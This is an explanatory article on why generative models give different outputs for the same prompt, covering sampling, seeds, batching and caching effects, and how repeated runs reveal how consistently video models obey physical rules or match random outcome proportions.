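# Run-to-run variation in generative models and single-sample scores for rule compliance

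## Why does the same prompt give different outputs?

A generative model is a neural network that produces new text, images, video or code in response to a prompt. Language models, video models and agents usually give a different output when a user submits the same prompt again. Language models write text, and chatbots run on them. Video models turn a written description, often with a still picture for the first frame, into a clip of a few seconds. Agents are language models that run in a loop with tools, so their text can trigger a database search, a refund or a change to a file.

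Outputs from the same prompt often differ only in wording or camera movement. The difference matters when the output has to follow a rule, whether an instruction in the prompt, such as a word limit, or a law of physics in a realistic video, because one output may follow the rule and the next may break it. Researchers test rule compliance with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a fixed scoring method, and many benchmarks use only one output per prompt. How informative such a score is depends on where the variation comes from and how large it is.

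### How a model draws its output

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula converts the scores to probabilities. If z_i is the raw score of token i, its probability is

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where T is the temperature, a setting that the user or the provider chooses. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a customer-service agent with four possible next moves, whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The temperature decides how far the best-scoring move dominates:

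| Next move | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose share of that interval contains it. At temperature 1, the order lookup covers 0 to 0.637 and escalation covers 0.637 to 0.839, so a draw of 0.7 selects escalation. At temperature 0.5, the same draw selects the order lookup. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the network uses the extended text to score candidates for the next token, so one different draw early on can lead to a completely different answer. At temperature 0, the formula would divide by zero, so most software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time. This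 is called greedy decoding, and it needs no random number.

The random numbers are pseudo-random, meaning that a deterministic algorithm generates them from a starting value called the seed. If the seed, model, prompt and arithmetic are all the same, the algorithm produces the same numbers and the model writes the same answer.

Chance enters differently in most current video models, which are diffusion models. They start with a block of random numbers, in effect a compressed clip of pure static. The network estimates how much of the block is noise, removes part of it, and repeats this for a number of steps, guided at each step by the prompt and any first frame. It works on all the frames at once. A decoder then turns the cleaned block into pictures. The seed fixes the starting static, and different static leads to a different clip, in which the ball might roll a little faster or bounce the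 other way. Some versions of the procedure also add fresh noise between steps, so the seed has to fix that noise too.

### Compliance as a probability

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Without State*, gave video models a picture of a ball at the top of a slope with a hump further along, and a prompt specifying only that the ball moves under gravity. Conservation of energy sets a rule for the ball's motion. If friction is ignored, a ball released from rest at height h₀ has a speed v at height h given by v² = 2g(h₀ − h), where g is the effective strength of gravity. Above h₀ the right-hand side is negative, so the ball cannot rise above its release height, and a hump 1.2 times that high must turn it back. Most of the models showed the ball going over the hump anyway.

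Suppose a user generates ten clips from this picture and prompt, and the ball turns back in seven of them. Each clip is one *run*, or sample, and each run has its own *seed*. The *judge* decides whether a clip obeyed the rule. Here it is a program that tracks the centre of the ball and records a crossing once the centre is 20 millimetres past the crest, but it can also be a person or another model. The *compliance probability*, written p, is the chance that one run on a given prompt obeys the rule. Seven clips in ten suggest a p of about 0.7, though ten runs give only a rough estimate. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) estimated the same kind of quantity by running Google's video model Veo 3 twelve times on each of 62 tasks and reporting the share of successes. They took a share above 0 as a sign that the model has the ability, and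 a share close to 1 as a sign that it solves the task reliably whatever the seed.

A *single-sample score* comes from one run per prompt. On the ball prompt, the score is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so it never equals the compliance probability of 0.7. For a benchmark of N prompts, the score is the average of N ones and zeros. Its expected value is the average of the N compliance probabilities, but the score from any one pass through the benchmark may be higher or lower.

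The value of p depends on the prompt and the whole system, including the temperature, the length of the clip and any changes the provider's software makes to the prompt before the model receives it. The same model can have different values of p on the same prompt at temperatures of 0.5 and 2.

### Variation at temperature zero

Language models often give different outputs for the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, which turns off deliberate sampling, so sampling is not the only cause of variation. The usual reference for the reason is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

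The root cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and round after every operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model performs a huge number of additions for each token, and doing them in a different order gives slightly different raw scores.

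The order of additions varies mainly because a server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes. The low-level routines, or kernels, choose how to divide up each sum according to that size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. When a request is alone, two processor units share the work and compute (a + b) + (c + d). When it arrives with three others, there is enough work for every unit, and a single unit adds a, b, c and d in turn. Many people had assumed instead that the order varies because thousands of processor cores finish their work in an unpredictable sequence. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is mostly wrong for language models by repeating the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics processor and getting exactly the same bits each time. The same set of requests would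 give the same results, but a user cannot see or control the other requests in the batch, so the answer to the same prompt can vary.

The effect is small at any one token, but it can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 shared the same first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab used kernels that keep the order of addition fixed regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

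Fixed-order kernels are slower, which is probably why few services use them. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, a batch of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some optimisation. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74 percent in the amount of text a server can produce. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output can cut the output of a whole batch by 56 percent, because every request in the batch must then use the slower kernels. *CoRun* keeps the fast kernels and controls the batch instead. It processes each prompt separately, then pads the batch with dummy entries to a constant size while generating the answers. This gives identical outputs at 15 to 324 percent higher throughput than the fixed-order kernels, but only for the same hardware, kernel version, number format and division of the model across processors. That limits how well one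 can reproduce somebody else's benchmark, since *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of graphics processors can also change the responses. The problem is worst in reasoning models, because their long chains of intermediate steps give an early rounding difference more room to grow.

Caching can also change a model's output. Servers store intermediate results from earlier requests and reuse them when a new request begins with the same text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this on eighty multi-step tool-use tasks at temperature zero, with a fixed seed and one request at a time to rule out batch effects. With reuse switched off, repeated runs matched in every token in all ten configurations tested. With reuse on, results computed from the cache differed from results computed afresh. For one seven-billion-parameter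 model, this happened in 37.4 percent of tasks at 16-bit precision and in 82.5 percent when the weights were compressed to four bits. Restoring the cache to the same state made both the cached and the fresh computations repeat exactly. The server was therefore deterministic, but its answer depended partly on what earlier traffic had left in the cache, which was not part of the request.

In a companion test on school mathematics, differences of this kind changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net change in accuracy. An average over many prompts can therefore look steady even though the result for a particular prompt depends on the state of a server.

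### Rewritten prompts, changing surroundings and new versions

Some providers use a language model to expand the user's prompt into a longer, more detailed description before passing it to the video model. Wiedemer and colleagues note that the Veo 3 interface does this, and they treat the two models as a single black box, so a success may not be due to the video model alone. They think it likely that in some tasks, such as Sudoku, the language model supplied the solution and the video model only drew it.

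A prompt rewriter can also add variation. *EmoTrace-Bench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for emotional expression in generated video, submitted the same 448 prompts to the hosted model Kling-3.0 three times, changing the seed but no other setting that the provider exposes. The expanded prompts still differed from batch to batch, so the three sets of videos differ both in starting noise and in the text the video model saw. The paper therefore describes the experiment as a measure of the system's end-to-end variability. This is the right measure for someone who wants to know what users will get, but it does not isolate the effect of the seed on the video model.

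An agent's output can also vary because its environment changes. Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent as a loop in which the model writes text, software reads the text as an action, a tool carries out the action, and the result goes back into the model's input. A web page, a database row or the time of day can differ between two runs, even if the seed is the same. The loop also magnifies small differences in wording. If one run searches a customer database for accounts that are "active" and another for accounts that are "active" or "pending", the searches differ by only a few tokens, but they return different records, which affect every later step. Anyone reporting an agent's compliance probability therefore has to say whether it includes variation in the environment. Replaying the same recorded tool results in each run gives the p for one fixed situation, while using live tools gives an average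 over whatever situations arise.

Outputs can also differ because the model version has changed. Sampling, batching, caching, rewriting and a shifting environment can all make runs differ while the model stays the same, and repeated runs can measure their combined effect. When a provider replaces the model, however, p itself may change, and the earlier runs came from a system that no longer exists. Users cannot always tell when this has happened. Wang and colleagues point out that a hosted system may change without a public identifier for the new version, and they could name such systems only by product name as of September 2026. Different answers a minute apart are most likely due to run-to-run variation, but answers three months apart could differ for either reason, so a test that spreads its runs over a long period risks mixing the two.

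### What a fixed seed settles

Reusing a seed reproduces the output on some systems but not others. In an appendix to *Motion Without State*, Li and colleagues report rerunning video models with the same seed and with prompt rewriting off. Four open-weight models that they ran on their own machines (LTX-2.3, LTX-2.5, a faster distilled version of LTX-2.5, and MiniMax-H3) reproduced every frame exactly. With Cosmos 3 Nano, 33 of 36 reruns produced identical files. Wan 2.2's reruns differed in 0.2 percent of the pixels by at most 7 grey levels, too little to alter the path of the ball. Of the closed models, ByteDance's Seedance models ignored the seed, and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 did not reproduce its clips when given the same seed.

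With closed models, nobody outside the company can regenerate a particular failure to study it. Their runs can still be used as repeated draws, which is how Li and colleagues treat the three clips per scene. With open models, a second run with the same seed returns the same clip, so a failure can be regenerated, but only runs with new seeds add information to an estimate of p.

Fixed seeds are useful for some purposes. Li and colleagues held the seed constant, where the model allowed it, while they changed a single feature of the scene or the prompt, so that a different starting noise could not explain the result. Hydari and Iqbal recommend seeded runs for tracking down faults. But an identical prompt means only that the user's input was the same. The noise, the batch, the cache, the expanded prompt and the state of the tools may all have differed, and a seed controls at best the noise. Seed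 0 is also no more typical than any other seed. If p is 0.7 on the ball prompt, about three seeds in ten give a clip that breaks the rule, and a benchmark that always uses one of those seeds will record a failure every time anyone repeats it.

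## How often do video models obey physical rules when a prompt is repeated?

Video models obey some physical rules much more consistently than others. When Google researchers ran Veo 3 twelve times on each of 62 tasks, it followed some physical rules in every clip, others in half the clips, and a few in only one. Such evidence is scarce because it requires many clips per prompt, and video is expensive to generate. *PVBench* (2026), a benchmark of physical plausibility, uses one fixed seed for its 600 groups of prompts. Most studies that repeat prompts use three to twelve runs, although *CaliBench* (2026) used 32 seeds per scene.

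### Twelve runs per task on Veo 3

For each task, Wiedemer and colleagues gave Veo 3 a starting picture and a written instruction, and decided for themselves which of the eight-second clips had succeeded. The tasks range from sharpening a blurred photograph to finding a way through a maze. These are some of the ones that involve physics or an explicit rule:

| Task | Successes in 12 runs |
|---|---|
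| A mirrored ball rolls through a room and reflects it correctly | 12 |
| A person lays a rigid vase on its side | 12 |
| A glass ball rolls through a room, which appears inverted in it | 11 |
| A hand lets go of a rock (buoyancy) | 10 |
| A person drapes a silk scarf over a vase | 8 |
| A hand lets go of a bottle cap (buoyancy) | 7 |
| Objects fall on Earth | 6 |
| Objects fall on the Moon | 6 |
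| Water fills connected containers in the right order | 6 |
| A Bunsen burner comes on (flammability) | 3 |
| A hand puts three pieces into the holes that match their shapes | 3 |
| A mouse walks through a maze without crossing a wall | 2 |
| Water runs through channels without spilling | 1 |
| Numbered bubbles pop in numerical order | 1 |
| A hand makes two metal balls circle each other in its palm | 1 |

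Veo 3 solved 13 of the 62 tasks in all twelve runs and 48 in only some runs. (The remaining task, interpreting an inkblot, has no right answer.) A benchmark with one clip per task could therefore have recorded either success or failure on nearly four-fifths of the tasks.

The 62 tasks are less informative about how often a rule fails on every run. The lowest success rate among them is one in twelve, but the paper lists Veo 3's outright failures separately, without success rates. In one of these failures, a falling glass lands without breaking and then turns itself upright. In another, two objects stop at the moment of collision, and then an invisible force seems to push them together.

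The rates also depend on what counts as success. In one task, a person has to get a walnut out of an aquarium. The person used a tool to do it in 11 of the 12 clips, a compliance rate of 0.92, but the tool passed through the glass in all but one of them. Under the stricter rule that solid objects do not pass through each other, the rate is 0.08.

The wording of a prompt also affects the success rate. Wiedemer and colleagues compared ten wordings for a task in which Veo 3 had to complete a symmetrical pattern. On random patterns, the model solved 4 percent with the worst wording and 68 percent with the best. They chose their other prompts carefully, and they regard their results as a lower bound on what the model can do. Each rate in the table is therefore an estimate of p for one picture and one wording, on a model from mid-2025. Newer models have since appeared, including Google's Veo 3.1,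 ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax-H3.

### Six runs per case in MME-CoF

A month later, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, tested Veo 3 on problems that mostly require more reasoning. Their benchmark, MME-CoF, has 59 cases in twelve categories, including physics, geometry, counting and chart reading. They generated six clips per case, graded the case good, moderate or bad, and reported the share of clips that succeeded. Cases graded bad always have a success rate of 0.

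Results varied considerably across the four illustrated physics cases. The reflection case had a high success rate, although small errors of angle or timing were common. A sliding object moved smoothly but violated the laws of motion. In the attraction case, objects did move together, but their motion did not reliably follow the strength of the forces. Gears often failed to mesh or turned at the wrong relative rates. Results varied similarly in the other categories. Veo 3 could trace a short path with few branches, though not in every run, and it failed almost every time on a long route with many branches.

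To compare six models, Guo and colleagues again made six clips per prompt and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, score each clip from 0 to 4. On physics, OpenAI's Sora 2 averaged 2.13 (standard deviation 1.32), Veo 3 averaged 1.44 (1.35), and Kling 1 averaged 0.60 (0.62). Scores varied a lot, but a single standard deviation per category combines differences in difficulty between prompts with differences between runs of the same prompt. Only the success rates for individual cases separate the two.

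The two papers reach different conclusions about Veo 3. Wiedemer and colleagues call it a zero-shot reasoner, meaning that it can solve problems it wasn't specifically trained to solve, while Guo and colleagues conclude that video models are not yet reliable zero-shot reasoners. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. Much of the rest comes from what each paper emphasises, since solving a task in two runs out of twelve is evidence of both some ability and poor reliability.

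### Four runs per task on newer models

The best repeated-run evidence on current models comes from *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on 40 tasks, with four clips per model for each task, or 1,280 clips in all. For most tasks, software measures quantities such as angles, periods and liquid levels in the clip and compares them with the relevant law. Clips score from 0 to 100, with up to 15 points for visual consistency and up to 85 for physics. A clip gets the physics points only if its consistency is at least 80 percent. A perfectly consistent clip that gets no credit for physics therefore scores 15.

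| Task | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax-H3 | Cosmos 3 Super | Wan 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid level in connected vessels | 97.0 | 98.2 | 97.7 | 93.1 |
| Repulsion of charged spheres | 98.3 | 97.2 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Reflection of a light ray | 96.2 | 49.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Free fall | 29.5 | 25.8 | 34.5 | 22.7 |
| Collision of equal masses | 25.4 | 26.1 | 14.5 | 14.8 |
| Melting ice with a stone inside | 15.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.0 |

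Each number is an average over four clips, and an average near either end of the scale narrows the possible scores of the individual clips more than one in the middle. An average of 0 means that all four clips scored 0, and an average of 93.1 means that none scored below 72. All eight models averaged at least 93.1 on the connected vessels, where a liquid at rest stands at the same height in every tube. All eight scored 0 for physics on the ice with the stone.

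An average of 50 could come from four half-right clips or from two good ones and two bad ones. MiniMax-H3's four reflection clips averaged 49.8, but according to the paper at least one failed the consistency check, which limits that clip to fewer than 12 points. At least one other clip must therefore have scored above 62. So this current model produced both a failed clip and a fairly good one from the same picture and prompt.

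In free fall, the distance fallen should grow with the square of the time, so doubling the time quadruples the distance. Every free-fall clip from all eight models passed the consistency check, yet the average score was only 26.6. Faulty measurement is unlikely to explain such low scores. When Gao and colleagues ran their software on 480 simple animations drawn to obey the laws, the animations averaged 97.5 for physics, though generated clips are harder to measure.

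Other 2026 benchmarks confirm that newer models still often break physical rules, but they provide less evidence about repetition. In *Do Joint Audio-Video Generation Models Understand Physics?* (2026), human judges assessed one clip for each of 268 prompts and passed a clip only if it satisfied every physical statement on its list. Seedance 2.0 passed on 66 percent of the prompts, Kling 3.0 Omni on 34 percent and Veo 3.1 on 22 percent. Because each prompt was run only once, the figure for Veo 3.1 could mean that it obeys the rules on about a fifth of the prompts every time, or on every prompt about a fifth of the time. In *CRONOS* (2026), which tests open models and sets thresholds for visual quality as well as physics, the strongest model met all the thresholds in 36 percent of its clips.

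### Balls that climb higher than they started

*Motion Without State*, the source of the ball-and-hump example, gives the clearest evidence that many violations are not due to chance. Li and colleagues made over 5,000 clips with nine models, usually with three seeds per scene, and compared the ball's path with a physical simulation. In the hump scenes, the ball starts from rest 80 millimetres above the bottom of a valley, and the hump on the far side is 0.70 to 1.20 times as high as the starting point.

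The ball should turn back at any hump taller than its release height of 80 millimetres, because energy conservation keeps it from rising higher. Rolling puts some of the energy into spin, which slows the ball but does not raise the height it can reach, and friction lowers that height slightly. Li and colleagues repeated the simulation 64 times for each hump, varying the friction, starting position and type of ball. No ball cleared a hump taller than the release height.

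In the generated clips, the ball cleared 43 of the 49 such humps that it reached. In the clips from six of the nine models, it cleared every hump it reached. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the probability of 43 or more crossings would be about three in a hundred million.

The ball crossed the lower humps 65 of 72 times, or 90 percent, and crossed the humps it could not physically clear 88 percent of the time. Raising the hump past the release height hardly changed what the models drew, even though it reverses the correct answer. A benchmark with only low humps would have given these models a compliance rate of 90 percent, which would have looked like evidence that they respect energy conservation.

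The ball's speed was also physically wrong. A real ball reaches the top of a taller hump more slowly. In the simulation, its speed at the crest falls from 53 percent of its speed at the foot, for the lowest hump, to zero for a hump as high as the release point. In Seedance 2.0 mini's videos, the figure stayed between 42 and 46 percent at all three heights tested, two of which a real ball could not clear. In related scenes where the ball rolls down one ramp and up another, it rose above its release height in 63 of 72 climbs. In 37 of those climbs, it reached the stop at the top of the second ramp, at least 1.3 times as high as the release point.

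In Wan 2.2's clips, the ball crossed only two of the six impossible humps, but this does not make the model an exception, because the outcome depended on the seed. With seed 0 the ball crossed all six humps, tall and low, and with seed 1 it turned back on all six, including the ones it should have cleared. The seed-1 clips of the tall humps obey the rule only because the ball turned back at every height with that seed. *PhysWeep* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two of three open models, where the seed sets a physical quantity to a fixed, wrong value regardless of what the prompt asks for.

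### How the prompt and the clip length change the physics

In another set of scenes, the ball leaves a launch ramp, bounces off three tilted plates and should land in a tray. Li and colleagues tried two prompts with the same first frame. One includes the outcome, with the ball bouncing "until it comes to rest in the tray". The other describes only a ball that leaves the track and moves under gravity, without mentioning the bounces or the tray.

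When the prompt named the outcome, the ball ended up in the tray in 98 to 100 percent of usable clips for six of the seven models tested, compared with about 91 percent of the time in simulation. But the ball usually took the wrong route. It hit the three plates in the correct order in 12 to 24 percent of clips from the closed models and in none from the open ones. As with the walnut, the same clips give a compliance rate near 1 for one rule and near 0 for another.

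Li and colleagues tested how many of these arrivals the ball's own motion could explain. They took clips in which the ball had gone the wrong way, noted its position and velocity as it left the last correct bounce (or the launch ramp if there was none), and let the simulator continue from there. The simulated balls reached the tray in 24 to 86 percent of cases. For six of the seven models, the generated balls reached it more often than the simulated ones, by between 14 percentage points for Wan 3.0 and 76 for Seedance 2.0 mini. The seventh model, Wan 2.2, got the ball into the tray in only 47 percent of clips, which was below its simulated rate.

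Generated clips often run in slow motion, but the simulator needs real-time speeds, so the size of this excess depends on the assumption used to convert them. When Li and colleagues instead converted the speeds using the gravity implied by each model's own clips, the excess was 29 to 43 points in all seven models. The individual figures are therefore uncertain, but the excess appears in at least six models under both conversions.

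With the neutral prompt, arrivals dropped by 33 to 96 points. Some of that drop occurred because the neutral prompt also slowed the ball, so many clips ended before it had finished moving. Among clips in which the ball finished moving, the drop remained clear for Cosmos 3 Nano (92 points) and Wan 2.2 (42 points), but the other five models had too few such clips to tell. Many physics benchmarks state the expected outcome in the prompt, so their scores may partly measure how well a model follows instructions.

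Clip length also affected the motion. Li and colleagues generated the same scenes with the same seeds at three, five and eight seconds. In three of the four models tested, the motion lasted longer almost in proportion to the clip, although a real ball takes the same time to roll down a track however long the camera runs. With MiniMax-H3, the ball reached the end of the track 90 to 93 percent of the way through the clip at every length.

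This changes the strength of gravity that a viewer would infer. An object starting from rest with constant acceleration a travels at²/2 in time t, so if the same distance takes k times as long, the acceleration is k² times smaller. Stretching a clip from three to eight seconds makes k about 2.67 and k² about 7.1. Apparent gravity measured from the clips was 5.6 to 7.3 times higher in the three-second versions than in the eight-second ones. Repeating the eight-second prompt with more seeds would not reveal the problem, because the runs would share the same stretched timing.

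These scenes are artificial, with a single ball on a computer-drawn board, so Li and colleagues also built eight of them on a table and used photographs as the first frames. The main patterns held in the photographed scenes. The study did not test other objects or more complicated scenes, where the rates could be quite different.

### Chance and systematic violations

A low compliance rate can have two causes, which call for different responses. *Chance violations* occur on prompts where p is somewhere in the middle. They are partly due to chance, and another run may well obey the rule. *Systematic violations* occur where p is close to 0, so the model breaks the rule in all or nearly all runs and repeating the prompt does not help. When p is close to 1, the model obeys the rule on that prompt with almost any seed.

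Veo 3 succeeded in six of twelve attempts at falling objects, a rate in the middle of the range. Success rates were near 1 on liquid in connected vessels for all eight models that Gao and colleagues tested, and near 0 on the impossible humps for most of the models in *Motion Without State*. The same model can have a high, middling or low success rate depending on the prompt. Seedance 2.5 handled reflection well in all four runs but got no physics points in any run on the ice with the stone. A label such as "this model obeys physics 60 percent of the time" hides these differences between prompts.

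One sign of a systematic violation is that errors tend to go in the same direction. In *PhysQ2QBench*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared objects within the same clip, such as two pendulums of different lengths. A pendulum's period grows with the square root of its length, so a pendulum four times as long should take twice as long to swing. The objects behaved too much alike in 77.2 percent of MiniMax-H3's clips and 73.7 percent of Seedance 2.5's, whereas random scatter around the correct ratio would understate the difference in only about half. The median clip showed 0.168 of the contrast predicted by physical law for MiniMax-H3 and 0.330 for Seedance. These figures pool many scenes, so they show a general tendency but don't give p for any one prompt.

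Li and colleagues found a similar bias for a ball rolling down a straight slope. The distance rolled should grow with time to the power 2, or to the power 1 if the speed were constant. The nine models' typical powers varied widely, between 0.5 and 1.6, but all were below 2, so the ball typically didn't pick up speed as it should.

Taking a vote across repeated clips can also fail to correct systematic errors. Wiedemer and colleagues gave Veo 3 visual puzzles in which it had to reflect or rotate an object in the same way as an example. It scored below the one-in-three rate expected from random guessing. Taking the most common answer from up to ten clips lowered the score further, because Veo 3 tended to reflect or rotate the object about the wrong axis.

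### What three, six and twelve runs can establish

A 95 percent confidence interval shows how rough an estimate of p is. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in at least 95 percent of repeated experiments. For 6 successes in 12 runs, the lower limit is the value of p at which 6 or more successes would happen only 2.5 percent of the time. In symbols, it is the p that solves

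Σ_{k=6}^{12} C(12, k) p^k (1 − p)^{12−k} = 0.025,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 12 runs succeed. The solution is 0.21. The upper limit, at which 6 or fewer successes would be equally rare, is 0.79. This is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval, and it assumes that the runs are independent draws with the same p. It gives the following ranges:

| Runs on one prompt | No run obeys | About half obey | Every run obeys |
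|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 to 0.71 | 0.09 to 0.99 (2 of 3) | 0.29 to 1 |
| 6 | 0 to 0.46 | 0.12 to 0.88 (3 of 6) | 0.54 to 1 |
| 12 | 0 to 0.26 | 0.21 to 0.79 (6 of 12) | 0.74 to 1 |

Three runs provide very little information about a single prompt. If p is 0.5, all three will fail one time in eight, so three failures are weak evidence of a systematic violation. The case for a systematic violation in *Motion Without State* therefore rests on the same failure recurring at two hump heights, on the ramps and across most of the models, rather than on any single set of three clips.

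Six runs, as in MME-CoF, can distinguish a rule that usually holds from one that usually fails, but six failures in six are still compatible with a success probability p of 0.46. Twelve runs separate the extremes well. Veo 3's twelve successes with the mirrored ball put p above 0.73, while its single success with the channels puts p below 0.39. Twelve runs cannot separate adjacent results in the Veo 3 table, such as the falling objects with six successes and the bottle cap with seven, because their intervals overlap almost completely.

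## What can a set of runs show that no single run can?

A set of runs can show whether a model produces random events in the right proportions. A fair die can land on any face, so a single clip in which it lands on three shows no error. But if 32 clips made from the same picture and prompt all show a three, the model is not simulating a fair die. A fair die would give the same face 32 times in a row with probability 6 × (1/6)³², or less than one in 10²⁴.

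Repeated runs can also show that the seed, not the prompt, sets a physical quantity such as the strength of gravity. Repeated recordings of real experiments show how closely we can expect a model to match reality.

### Fixed rules and random processes

Most of the physical rules discussed so far are deterministic, so every run has to obey them. For the ball and the tall hump, the correct compliance probability is 1, and a single clip of the ball going over proves a violation.

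A random process has more than one correct outcome, each with its own probability, and the runs have to match those probabilities as a group. Dice and coins follow deterministic laws, but how they land depends on tiny differences in speed and angle. As *CaliBench* points out, a starting picture is too coarse to show these differences. A video model therefore has to spread its clips over all the outcomes the picture allows.

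Let r_i be the true probability of outcome i, given the starting picture and the prompt, and let m_i be the probability that the model's clip shows that outcome. A model is *calibrated* if m_i = r_i for every outcome. A weaker requirement is that the model can produce every possible outcome, so that m_i is above zero wherever r_i is. Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *PAWBench*, separate these two requirements because a model can meet only the weaker one, just as a die that lands on six half the time can still show every face.

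Video models get little direct training in these proportions. *Comparing Each Generation with Independent Siblings Gives Video World Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that training data usually pair each starting scene with only one recorded future. Such data don't include a second roll of the same die from the same position, so the model has to infer the proportions from other scenes.

### How CaliBench measures calibration

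The AI company Odyssey published *CaliBench* in August 2026. It tests six models that turn a picture and a prompt into a video: Cosmos 3 Super, HappyHorse 1.0, Runway Gen-4.5, Seedance 2.0, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.7. Each model generated 32 clips for each of nine scenes, with only the seed changing among the 32. That makes 1,728 clips in total.

All nine scenes have outcomes with known or assumed probabilities. Two show a Galton board, in which a ball falls through ten rows of pegs and is equally likely to bounce left or right at each row. The ball lands in one of 11 bins, and the probability of bin k is C(10, k − 1)/2¹⁰, or 24.6 percent for the middle bin and about 0.1 percent for each end bin. Three scenes have two equally likely outcomes: a ball rolls into a Y-shaped fork, a person reaches a T-junction, and a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) ends up to the left or right of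 its pivot. The other four scenes show a die with six equally likely faces, a card with four possible suits, a lottery machine with 20 balls, and a roulette wheel with 18 red pockets, 18 black and one green.

It is not obvious that the pendulum is equally likely to end on the left or the right, so the researchers simulated it many times with tiny changes to the release angles. Over the lengths of the clips, the share of runs ending on the left stayed between 45% and 55%. An equal split is less certain for the T-junction, since real people may not turn left exactly half the time.

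Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model that can read images and video, recorded the outcome of each clip. It agreed with a human on 152 of 162 clips. Some clips have no readable outcome, for example because several balls appear on the Galton board or the pendulum comes apart. The share of a video generator's clips that have a readable outcome is its *scorability*, written ρ.

For the readable clips, *CaliBench* calculates the *total variation distance* between the observed and true proportions:

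TV = ½ Σ_i |m̂_i − r_i|,

where m̂_i is the share of readable clips that show outcome i. The distance is 0 if the proportions match exactly, and it can be read as the share of clips that would need a different outcome to make them match.

If a model always shows the same face of the die, that face has a share of 1 instead of 1/6, and the other five have a share of 0 instead of 1/6. The distance is then

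½ (5/6 + 5 × 1/6) = 5/6, or about 0.83.

All 32 of Veo 3.1's dice clips had a readable outcome, and each could have looked plausible by itself, but they all showed the same face.

A single clip can't reveal this problem, because the observed share is always 1 for one face and 0 for the rest. The distance is therefore 5/6 for every model, including a perfectly calibrated one.

### Which outcomes went missing

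The table gives the total variation distance for each model, with the share of readable clips in brackets. A dash means only one clip was readable.

| Scene | Wan | Seedance | HappyHorse | Veo | Runway | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball at a fork | 0.25 (100%) | 0.19 (100%) | 0.00 (94%) | 0.24 (97%) | 0.12 (91%) | 0.06 (84%) |
| Person at a junction | 0.21 (97%) | 0.19 (100%) | 0.12 (100%) | 0.50 (100%) | 0.03 (100%) | 0.02 (84%) |
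| Die | 0.68 (100%) | 0.42 (100%) | 0.80 (97%) | 0.83 (100%) | 0.40 (94%) | 0.28 (100%) |
| Card suit | 0.58 (56%) | 0.50 (91%) | 0.50 (38%) | 0.50 (34%) | – (3%) | – (3%) |
| Lottery ball | 0.69 (88%) | 0.40 (75%) | 0.95 (78%) | 0.90 (59%) | 0.50 (62%) | 0.70 (22%) |
| Roulette colour | 0.26 (69%) | 0.12 (84%) | 0.19 (97%) | 0.11 (66%) | 0.12 (22%) | 0.47 (38%) |
| Galton board, realistic | 0.71 (69%) | 0.27 (59%) | 0.58 (88%) | – (3%) | 0.37 (56%) | 0.50 (19%) |
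| Galton board, drawn | 0.75 (91%) | 0.66 (88%) | 0.68 (91%) | 0.49 (97%) | 0.20 (88%) | – (3%) |

Most models concentrated their clips on a few outcomes, and some showed only one. Veo 3.1's distance of 0.50 at the junction means that all 32 people turned the same way. HappyHorse's 0.95 on the lottery means that all 25 readable clips showed the same ball drawn. But in HappyHorse's clips of the fork, the ball went down each side exactly 15 times. A good result in one scene therefore does not guarantee a good result in another, and no model was best in every scene.

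The distances can be compared along a row but not down a column, because chance alone produces a larger distance when there are more possible outcomes. With 32 readable clips, a perfectly calibrated model would still have an average distance of about 0.07 on the fork, 0.16 on the die and 0.32 on the lottery.

To combine the scenes, *CaliBench* first removes this expected chance distance, written E[TV], and then counts every unreadable clip as a complete error:

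e = (TV − E[TV]) / (1 − E[TV])

score = (1 − ρ) + ρe.

The average score over the nine scenes ranged from 0.39 for Seedance 2.0 to 0.65 for Veo 3.1. A perfectly calibrated model whose clips were all readable would usually score between −0.04 and 0.04.

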